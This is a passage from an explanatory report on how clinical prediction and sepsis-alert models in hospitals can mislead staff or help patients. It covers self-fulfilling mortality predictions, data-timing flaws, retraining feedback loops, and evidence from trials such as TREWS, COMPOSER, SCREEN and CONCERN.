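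Staff could also treat sepsis too late if they wait for a prediction from a model that is working as designed. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models learn to predict.

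Suppose a patient meets the definition of sepsis at 8 a.m. and a model predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. A low score at 2 a.m. counts as correct, although the surveyed clinicians would typically have started antibiotics at 1 a.m. At one of the four health systems that tested the second Epic model, the median warning time was 1.9 hours, so a correct alert there would typically arrive about five hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics. The gap could be smaller on a real unit, because a survey about sepsis prompts clinicians to consider the diagnosis.

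Delays in treating sepsis probably matter. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note that prompt antibiotics and fluids are associated with lower mortality. But that association does not show that a low score has caused a delay, and close monitoring in an ICU may limit any delay.

### The patient in the next bed

At a PPV of 4% and seven minutes per full check, staff would spend 168 minutes checking false alerts for every true one. Busy nurses will shorten or skip many of these checks, but the checks they do make still take time they could have spent on other patients.

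Suppose the nurse is examining the woman with pneumonia after a false alert when the man's noradrenaline syringe runs out. His blood pressure collapses, and his kidneys are injured. The woman's record shows a harmless false alert and the man's shows an empty syringe but no alert, so someone reviewing either record alone would not connect the two events. Researchers would also miss his injury if they followed only flagged patients, so they would have to count outcomes for everyone on the unit.

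The video study by Bonafide's team comes closest to observing this route to harm, but it measured how quickly nurses responded to device alarms, not whether patients were harmed.

### When a predicted death comes true

A prediction of death can be self-fulfilling if it leads staff to withdraw treatment. In a hypothetical group of 100 ICU patients, a model flags 40 as likely to die. With full treatment, 24 of the 40 would die and 16 would live. Of the 60 unflagged patients, 12 would die. If staff instead withdraw treatment from all 40 flagged patients, all 40 die, including the 16 who would have lived.

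| | Staff treat everyone | Staff withdraw treatment from flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 40 flagged patients | 24 | 40 |
| Deaths among 60 other patients | 12 | 12 |
| Total deaths | 36 | 52 |
| PPV | 60% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The decision causes 16 more deaths, yet the model now looks better because every patient it flags dies, which makes every flag correct. The same happens on a smaller scale if staff withdraw treatment from only ten flagged patients, four of whom would have lived. Deaths rise from 36 to 40, the PPV rises to 70% and the AUROC rises to 0.75.

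These numbers hold only if the patients who would have lived also wanted to continue treatment. Doctors and families often stop treatment because a patient would not want to survive with severe disability, and a death that follows such a choice is not an injury. The danger is that an overconfident forecast, whether from software or from a doctor, can distort the choice.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal version of this argument. In its setting, doctors either give or withhold a treatment, an outcome either happens or does not, and one patient feature has two possible values. Before they have the prediction model, doctors treat everyone or no one. Once they have it, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold.

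Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it:

AUROC after deployment ≥ AUROC before deployment

A prediction model is harmful, as defined here, if one group of patients does worse than under the old policy. Some models are provably both harmful and self-fulfilling. When doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, the model is self-fulfilling whenever the treatment harms no group. If doctors had previously treated everyone, the model is also harmful, because the patients who lose a helpful treatment do worse. The proof does not depend on how accurate the model was on past records.

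A change in AUROC can therefore mean opposite things, depending on how doctors use the score and what they did before:

| Who receives treatment under the model | Earlier practice | A rise in AUROC means | A fall in AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good expected outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
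| Patients with a good expected outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The first row resembles an alert that prompts extra treatment. If the treatment works, fewer high-risk patients have the event the model predicted, and the model appears to get worse. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC might then withdraw an alert that is saving lives.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. Their main example is radiotherapy for advanced cancer. The table is a warning against simple readings of accuracy, but it should not be used as a test for a real unit because ICU doctors rarely treat everyone or no one.

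Another measure, calibration, can reveal that something has changed. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 60% of the patients given a 60% risk of death die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have helped anyone, because either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect.

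In the example with 100 patients, the model predicts a 60% risk of death for the flagged group, but 100% die after staff withdraw treatment. A hospital would see the mismatch but could conclude that the model had underestimated the danger. If it then retrained the model on the new deaths, the model would predict a 100% risk for similar patients, and doctors would have even more reason to stop treatment.

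The problem can begin before a hospital starts using a model, because the training records contain deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment. Samadi, Nikulina and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o and the quest for machine learning interpretability*, built a model of death within seven days from the records of 16,018 ventilated ICU patients. They excluded patients who died on their first ICU day or spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator, but list no exclusion for withdrawn treatment. Such a model may partly predict doctors' decisions to withdraw treatment. By contrast, *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Sepsis* (2025) follows the AI Clinician's method and leaves out admissions in which doctors withdrew treatment.

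Hospitals already have scores that could influence decisions to withdraw treatment. A review described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found an average AUROC of 0.76 for Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, below the range Epic had reported. The review covered many settings and did not examine whether doctors withdrew treatment because of the score.

### A doctor's suspicion in the data

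Hospital records contain clinicians' judgements as well as patients' symptoms, and models can learn from both. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. Their performance was close to published results for models built on full records.

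The test by Kamran's team showed that the first Epic sepsis model relied heavily on such clues. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that before a blood culture was ordered, the model gave higher scores to only 53% of the patients who developed sepsis.

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. This left relatively little data from before doctors acted, which may explain part of the model's poor result. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organizations had published studies of the same model in clinical use that found positive effects on patients.

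A late alert mostly wastes time, but unsuspected sepsis is more dangerous. If no doctor suspects sepsis, nobody orders cultures or lactate, so the score stays low and seems to support the team's mistaken view. Conversely, if a doctor wrongly suspects sepsis and orders the tests, the score may rise and look like an independent second opinion, although it only reflects the doctor's guess. Both scenarios follow from how the model works, but they rest on assumptions about what clinicians would do.

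Removing orders from the data would not fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that a worried team may also measure vital signs more often. They distinguish this dependence on the team's actions from data leakage, in which a model uses information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. A doctor's order is already in the record when the model reads it, so a check for leakage will not reveal the dependence.

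### Doses the data cannot support

A treatment recommender has a harder task, because it must learn the effect of a dose from patients whose doctors chose that dose based on their condition. The sickest patients receive the most treatment and die most often. If the program's data leave out some of what worried the doctors, it may wrongly attribute those deaths to the treatment. Liu and colleagues found that this biased learned sepsis policies against aggressive treatment. However, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors had given, so the bias does not determine every result.

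Rare treatments are another problem. The AI Clinician's patient states and possible actions make 18,750 combinations, and its training records contain, on average, at most about 16 four-hour blocks for each. Doctors use some doses far more than others, so many combinations must have much less data. The program by Liu and colleagues therefore estimates its confidence, identifies treatments that are rare in its training data and offers several options.

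The reward used to train a program can also teach it the wrong behaviour. *ABC'S of AI* examines a learned rule for starting vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure. The program lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 point each time the noradrenaline dose fell. If those were the only terms, and early and late points counted equally, 20 dose reductions would cancel out a death. The article warns that small rewards could add up this way and distort the rule.

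*Off by a beat*, by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes a more basic flaw concerning the order of events. According to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), they found it in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, including their own earlier work. The university's account does not specify whether the AI Clinician was among them.

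The flaw arises when developers divide a patient's record into equal blocks of time. They summarize the measurements from each block, which they can do only after the block ends. They then pair that summary with the treatment given during the same block, as if doctors had seen the summary before choosing the treatment.

Suppose the blood pressure of the man on noradrenaline drops just after midnight. The nurse doubles the dose, and his pressure is back to normal from half past twelve until four. The summary for midnight to four shows mostly normal pressure, and the flawed method pairs it with the doubled dose. The program may learn that staff double the dose for patients with normal pressure, when the doubled dose had brought the pressure back to normal.

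The correction is to pair each summary with the treatment in the next block:

flawed pair: (state from block t, treatment from block t)

corrected pair: (state from block t, treatment from block t + 1)

In the example, the program would link the patient's condition between midnight and four with the dose he received between four and eight.

Emory University reports that the flawed programs would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, a program with the flaw left mortality unchanged, while a corrected one reduced it by 8 to 10%. The simulated harm was therefore a missed reduction in mortality. Some patients could still have done worse and others better without changing the average. The 8 to 10% reduction is an estimate, because no patient received treatment from the corrected program.

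Developers can easily miss the flaw because test data prepared in the same way contain the same error. The program then scores well on a test that also gives it data on a treatment's effects before it chooses the treatment.

Even correctly ordered four-hour blocks can cause problems, because doctors do not make decisions every four hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* concludes that forcing their decisions into a fixed schedule produces programs that adapt poorly when the timing varies. Standard tests on past records do not reveal this weakness if developers have divided those records the same way. That study used simulations not involving sepsis. Sun and Tang (2026) studied sepsis in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and got the best and most stable overall results with blocks of one or two hours.

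A doctor has to accept a bad recommendation before it can harm a patient. In the Imperial simulation, ICU doctors would have stopped 83% of extreme doses, but a program with misaligned data could also make moderate errors that are harder to notice.

### Retraining on changed outcomes

Hospitals retrain models because patients and treatments change. But a successful model also changes the outcomes from which its replacement will learn.

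Suppose 100 patients show an early pattern of kidney and blood pressure problems. Without early treatment 40 would die, and with it 10 would. The first model estimates their risk of death at 40% and alerts the staff, who treat everyone early, so 10 die. A new model trained on these patients estimates the risk at 10%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the new model sends no alert for the next 100 patients with the same pattern. If staff have come to depend on the alert, they treat these patients late and 40 die.

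The new model's estimate is correct for a hospital where the old alerts are still running. But a doctor reading the score wants to know what will happen without extra treatment, and the new data no longer show that. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) makes this distinction and argues that safe updating needs recent data from patients whose care no model influenced.

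Vaid and his co-workers simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). They used records of 130,000 critical care admissions to Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and to Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after ICU admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

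| What the simulated hospital does | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uses a model of death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then develops a model of death | The model of death loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

If these are relative losses, the specificity of a model that predicts death would fall from 80% to between 49 and 73% after one retraining. The model would then wrongly flag 27 to 51% of patients who would survive, instead of 20%. Staff would receive more false alerts, which could lead them to treat patients needlessly or ignore true alerts.

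In the second scenario, preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it. The records used to build a later model therefore contain a weaker link between early warning signs and death, which makes that model less accurate. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that in the third scenario, acting on one model's predictions makes the other model's predictions obsolete.

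The size of these feedback effects in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works. The simulation also does not show that retraining is always harmful. Retraining improved a model that predicts death or readmission after intensive care, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model*. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a study of emergency triage, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. That study was a simulation on past patients, whose care the predictions could not affect, so it tested the benefit of fresh data without the feedback.

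How a model is retrained may also matter. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes another study of ICU records, in which repeated updates could raise the false positive rate while the AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone.

### Why injuries are hard to confirm

None of these studies documents a case in which a predictive model's error led to a confirmed injury in an ICU patient. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because few of the studies looked for injuries and such cases would be difficult to recognise.

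Intensive care patients are already very ill, so an investigator usually cannot tell whether late treatment caused a particular death. Suppose late treatment raises the risk of death from 30 to 40% in a group of 100 patients. Forty die, but 30 of them would have died anyway, so for any one death there is a 75% chance that prompt treatment would not have prevented it.

The patient's record may not show what influenced a decision. It can show that an alert appeared and that a doctor ordered antibiotics ten minutes later, but not whether the doctor had already decided to order them. A low score that reassures someone leaves even less evidence, because it triggers no alert and requires no response. Vaid's team recommended that hospitals track the patients whose care was affected by predictions. Without such tracking, an incident report might mention a late diagnosis or a wrong dose but not the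 model.

Comparing groups of patients avoids some of these problems. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that outcomes before and after a model's introduction may differ for reasons other than the model, such as a new treatment policy. They prefer trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model. Such comparisons can reveal harm that nobody would see in a single case. For example, a trial of kidney-injury alerts found more deaths with the alerts than without them at some of its hospitals.

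A trial can still miss a small effect. If false alerts raised ICU mortality from 20.0 to 20.3%, a trial would need about 280,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Randomizing caregivers or units instead of individual patients would raise that number.

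## What happened to patients where prediction alerts were introduced

Most hospitals that have published results after introducing prediction alerts report fewer deaths. Two large randomized trials also found lower mortality, but most of their patients were much less ill than those in intensive care, and one trial tested a simple rule rather than a predictive model. There is much less evidence from intensive care itself, where the main randomized trial had 142 patients.

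Published results may also be better than those of the average deployment, because hospitals have little reason to write up an alert that made no difference. Many studies don't examine patient outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of sepsis models in emergency care, included 11 studies, of which only three did.

### Quick and slow responses to TREWS

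TREWS, the sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins, ran in three community and two academic hospitals. It alerted the treating clinicians, who opened a page in the patient's record and entered whether they thought the patient had sepsis. Over two years it screened 469,419 encounters and sent 31,591 alerts, or about seven per 100 encounters, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, an unusually high response rate, and evaluated 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

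The main outcome study, by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies that about 14.3% of patients died with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% without it.

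All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones and cannot show how many patients would have died without TREWS. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* that nobody randomized how clinicians responded, so quick and slow responders may have differed in other ways that affected survival.

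Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which may both answer alerts late and give worse care. A hypothetical case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose TREWS flags 500 septic patients in quiet periods, when 14% die, and 500 in busy periods, when 22% die. Clinicians confirm 80% of alerts within three hours in quiet periods and 40% in busy ones. Even if confirming an alert does nothing for the patient, 16.7% of patients whose alerts are confirmed within three hours die, compared with 20.0% of the others. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the real study.

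Adams told Freethink that such factors had little effect on how clinicians responded. If so, the bias would be small. In the example, the false difference would fall to 0.3 points if quick confirmation rates were 62% in quiet periods and 58% in busy ones. The team also adjusted for how ill patients were when they arrived, but it could only use recorded data, which is a poor guide to how stretched a team was or how ill a patient looked.

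The study could also understate the benefit of a quick response, because clinicians may confirm sepsis fastest in patients who are plainly very ill and therefore more likely to die. The Food and Drug Administration has since cleared TREWS for sale, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. No published trial has tested the system by randomizing hospitals or patients.

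### COMPOSER, before and after

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. The University of California San Diego introduced it in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert appeared with the main factors behind the score. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without an answer. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts per month.

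*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before a prediction alert was introduced with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The study reported that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%, or 22 fewer deaths over five months.

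In-hospital mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before the alert to 9.5% after it. The reported benefit is larger, at 1.9 points, because it compares the 9.5% with a forecast of what mortality would have been without the alert. The team used a statistical model that accounted for the season, the patients and the existing trend, and it forecast 11.4%. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from a forecast rise in mortality that did not happen.

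The forecast may be right, since sepsis deaths tend to rise in winter and the alert ran from December to April. But the earlier period included less than two full winters, both during the COVID-19 pandemic, so there was little data for estimating a seasonal pattern. The observed mortality of 9.5% was also only just below the forecast's 95% interval of 9.8 to 13.0%.

The alert may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. Patients entered the study only if staff had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics, and a sepsis alert encourages both. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis per day before the alert was introduced and 7.9 per day afterwards. If the extra patients were mild cases whom staff would previously not have treated, mortality among "septic" patients would fall even if the alert saved nobody. The published percentages are consistent with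 this, since they imply that about 0.74 patients with sepsis died per day before the alert was introduced and 0.75 per day afterwards.

That calculation does not show that COMPOSER failed. Sepsis may have been more common that winter, in which case a steady number of deaths would be a success. The two groups also had similar organ dysfunction and lactate levels when sepsis began, which is some evidence against an influx of mild cases. Still, measuring deaths among all emergency department patients would have avoided the problem.

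After the alerts were introduced, the share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse had promised to notify a doctor, although nurses presumably made that promise about the patients who looked most septic. The fall in mortality was significant at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients but not at the specialist academic centre. Boussina and colleagues did not measure what happened to flagged patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so the result does not include any harm from needless antibiotics.

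Their design is stronger than most comparisons of this type because they tried to account for trends. A plain before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the alert from that of other changes made at the same time, including staff training, new treatment rules and the attention that comes with any new project. That attention may fade, and 145 days is too short to see whether it did.

### Alerts that call a rapid response team

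Other hospitals send the alert to a rapid response team instead of the bedside staff. The team is a small group, usually with critical care training, that visits ward patients who are getting worse.

The largest recent example is RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, which uses the Epic Deterioration Index. The index recalculates each patient's risk of serious decline every 15 minutes. When a score reaches the highest of three risk levels, the system texts the team the main reason for the alert, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It sends no text if the patient is already receiving intensive care, is on comfort care only or has had a recent alert (HIT Consultant, 2026).

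Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covering 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response visit rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

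The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82. HIT Consultant presents this as an 18% reduction in mortality, but an odds ratio overstates the reduction in risk when deaths are this common. With a starting mortality of 23.1%, an odds ratio of 0.82 gives a mortality of about 19.8%, a relative reduction of 14%. The raw figures give an odds ratio of 0.76, so differences between the earlier and later patients explain part of the unadjusted fall.

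This was another before-and-after study. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* (2024) reports that, besides this alert, the health system had introduced a sepsis alert and begun formal reviews of patient deaths. The researchers themselves credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and the two kinds of notification.

Nahass and colleagues found no clear change in mortality among patients whose scores came close to the threshold without reaching it. If death reviews or better sepsis care had caused the whole improvement, these patients should have benefited too. This evidence is helpful but not decisive, because a sepsis programme might help the sickest patients most, and a modest improvement could be hard to detect in a group with fewer deaths.

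In-hospital mortality is also an imperfect measure for a programme like this. A rapid response visit often leads to a conversation about what the patient wants. Some patients then go home or to a hospice to die, and their deaths aren't counted as hospital deaths.

An earlier programme at 19 hospitals of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, avoided several of these problems. Nurses in a remote centre reviewed the records of flagged ward patients and passed their findings to the local rapid response team. The hospitals started at different times, so researchers could compare flagged patients with patients whose scores would have triggered an alert had their hospital already started the programme. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) reports that mortality within 30 days was 16% lower in relative terms with the programme (adjusted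 relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). This included deaths at home, and a trend affecting all the hospitals equally could not have produced the difference. However, the hospitals did not start in random order, and the programme excluded patients in intensive care.

The Stanford study *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* took place on four general medicine units, where a score of 65 triggered an alert that nurses and doctors responded to together. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the threshold. A patient who peaks at 64 is nearly as ill as one who peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert, so a sudden difference in outcome at 65 is probably an effect of the alert. Rapid response calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests, counted together,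 were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The interval is wide because few of the 9,938 patients had scores near 65, and the method does not measure the alert's effect on patients with much higher scores.

The RWJBarnabas study in New Jersey counted more rapid response calls as a success because its alert was meant to summon the team, whereas the Stanford study counted fewer calls as a success because ward staff were meant to act first. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* also treats increased escalation as a good result. It reports that staff were 43% more likely to escalate care and that fewer patients died. Only outcomes such as death or lasting organ damage can be compared directly across these programmes.

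### Randomized trials of alerts on wards

The largest trial of sepsis alerts, SCREEN, covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2025, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the alert and groups of wards switch to it in random order until all have it. Before a ward switched, the software recorded alerts without showing them to anyone.

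The alert followed a rule that any nurse could apply by hand. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered alertness. About 15% of the 29,442 patients in the alert group triggered it. Compared with clinicians who could not see the alerts, those who could were 30% more likely to test lactate and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluid within 12 hours of an alert.

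In-hospital mortality at 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Fewer patients needed vasopressors, but more needed dialysis, more had emergency calls for a suspected cardiac arrest, and more developed *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. The infection result is a rare measurement of possible harm from the extra treatment that alerts lead to.

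The main weakness of SCREEN's design is that periods with the alert came later, on average, than periods without it, so the result depends on separating the alert's effect from other changes over time. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, and COVID-19 reached the hospitals while wards were switching to the alert. The researchers adjusted for time period, but this cannot fully correct for a disruption that large.

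The CONCERN trial (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) tested a predictive model based mainly on nurses' behaviour. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often and write more notes, and the model turns these patterns into a risk score that the whole team can see. Predictions based on clinicians' suspicions can merely repeat what a doctor already thinks, but this score can make colleagues aware of a worry they may not share.

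The team randomized 74 hospital units in two American health systems, covering 60,893 stays. Control units ran the model without showing staff its score, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death over time, was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% higher with the score, perhaps because staff recognised deterioration earlier.

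A 36% reduction is surprisingly large for a score that requires no particular action. With 74 units, one group can have sicker patients by chance, and the effect did shrink after adjustment. The direction of the result is believable, but the effect would probably be smaller at other hospitals. The patients were also far less ill on average than ICU patients, with a death rate below 1%.

Smaller trials in emergency departments mostly show faster treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems* reports that in a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had alerts from a predictive model, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial did not show a significant benefit to patients. Boussina and colleagues note that in a randomized project at one American hospital, patients in the group with alerts from the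 first version of the Epic Sepsis Model spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital.

### More deaths with kidney-injury alerts

A randomized trial can also show that an alert does harm. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 6,030 adult inpatients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, at six hospitals in one American health system. For half of them, chosen at random, a message with a link to a set of suggested orders appeared when a clinician opened the record.

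The alert used a fixed rule, not a learned model. It fired when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear from the blood, had risen by a set amount. It signalled a kidney injury that had already begun, so nobody could dismiss it as a doubtful forecast.

Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worse kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the usual-care group. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group (p = 0.003).

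Those two hospitals had only 765 patients, about 13% of the trial's total. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the seven-point difference is about 2 to 12 points. Chance is a serious possibility, because a trial that divides its patients in several ways will sometimes find a striking result in one small group. However, the p-value is low, and death as an outcome leaves little room for measurement error.

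If the harm was real, its cause is unknown, and no explanation has enough direct evidence to be preferred over the others. The alert may have led clinicians to give extra fluid to patients who could not tolerate it, or to stop a useful drug or delay a scan because either might strain the kidneys. Teaching hospitals have more junior doctors and specialists on site, who might question such a decision before it affected the patient. The alert could also have drawn attention away from the underlying illness, since kidney injury often results from another disease.

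The overall result may understate any benefit or harm because the same clinicians treated patients in both groups. A doctor who learned from the alert to check creatinine would probably also have checked it in patients without the alert. SCREEN and CONCERN reduced this problem by randomizing whole wards or units.

### Inside intensive care

The main randomized trial in intensive care is small and nearly ten years old. In *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm* (2017), Shimabukuro, Barton and colleagues randomized 142 patients in two ICUs at the University of California San Francisco. Both groups had the hospital's existing sepsis alert, and one also had alerts from a predictive model.

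Six of the 67 patients with the model died (9.0%), compared with 16 of the 75 without it (21.3%). The average hospital stay was also shorter with the model, at 10.3 days compared with 13.0. A confidence interval calculated from the deaths puts the reduction in mortality between about 1 and 24 percentage points, so the true benefit could be tiny or implausibly large. If two more patients had died in the first group and two fewer in the second, the difference would have been far from statistically significant. Some of the researchers worked for the company that made the model.

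A reduction in mortality from 21% to 9% would make the alert one of the most effective treatments in intensive care, which is a reason to doubt the result. Small trials with statistically significant results tend to overestimate the effect, because with so few patients only a very large difference can reach significance. If an alert lowered ICU mortality from 20% to 17%, about the same relative reduction as in SCREEN, a trial would need about 2,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is 37 times as many patients in total as in the San Francisco trial, and researchers would need even more if they randomized whole units.

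No trial of that size appears to have reported results from intensive care by late 2026. The best summary across settings is *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis of sepsis alerts. It found lower mortality overall, but a weaker effect in ICUs than in emergency departments and on general wards, which it attributes to the close monitoring ICU patients already receive.

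The ward programmes suggest another reason to expect less benefit from alerts in intensive care. Nahass told Rutgers Health that the aim was to "get a critical care eye on the patient sooner", and critical care staff are already watching the man recovering from bowel surgery and the woman with pneumonia.

False alerts may also do more harm in an ICU. A rapid response team can leave its base and lose perhaps half an hour examining a ward patient who turns out to be well, but an ICU nurse who makes the same check leaves another patient who is on noradrenaline. An alert that lowers deaths on wards could therefore have no net effect in an ICU, or a harmful one, even if it were equally accurate there.

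### Who responded, and what they had to do

A common explanation for the mixed results is that alerts work when a named person receives them, has a clear task and does not receive too many. The cases fit this explanation only loosely:

| Alert | Who received it | What they had to do | How often it fired | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Treating clinicians | Confirm or reject sepsis | About 7 alerts per 100 encounters | Lower after a quick confirmation |
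| COMPOSER | Emergency nurses | Decide whether to notify a doctor | 1.65 per nurse per month | Lower than forecast |
| Epic Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Assess the patient | At the highest risk level only | Lower than before |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses | Review the record and contact the rapid response team | Remote nurses filtered the alerts | Lower than at hospitals still waiting |
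| SCREEN | Ward nurses and doctors | Assess the patient for sepsis | In 15% of patients | Lower (randomized) |
| CONCERN | The whole care team | Nothing fixed | Score always visible | Lower (randomized) |
| Kidney-injury alert | Clinician opening the record | Consider suggested orders | In patients with a set rise in creatinine | Higher at two hospitals (randomized) |

COMPOSER, the RWJBarnabas programme and the Kaiser programme fit the explanation best. Each had a specific responder and a short task, and each limited the number of alerts that staff had to handle. But none of the three studies was randomized. Among the randomized ward trials, CONCERN had the largest relative reduction in deaths, even though it has no single responder or set task. The kidney alert went to a specific clinician and came with suggested orders, but it did not improve patient outcomes.

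The type of medical problem may matter more than the arrangement. Antibiotics treat sepsis, and a rapid response team can treat a patient who is struggling to breathe. Acute kidney injury has no comparable treatment, so a clinician who reads the alert at once and takes it seriously may still have nothing effective to offer.

Model accuracy does not explain the differences well either. SCREEN lowered deaths with a three-item rule, and the first Epic model was associated with more days at home in one small randomized project, despite its poor accuracy in outside tests. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with that Epic model and reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The paper suggests that TREWS did better partly because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it, but notes that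 the two systems also differ in their training data, definition of sepsis, setting and institutional support.

Because the seven alerts differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show what effect any one feature had. Hospitals that name a responder and limit their alerts probably also train staff well, monitor their results and have spare staff, any of which could lower deaths. The randomized trials do support the narrower claim that showing staff a warning can reduce deaths on wards.

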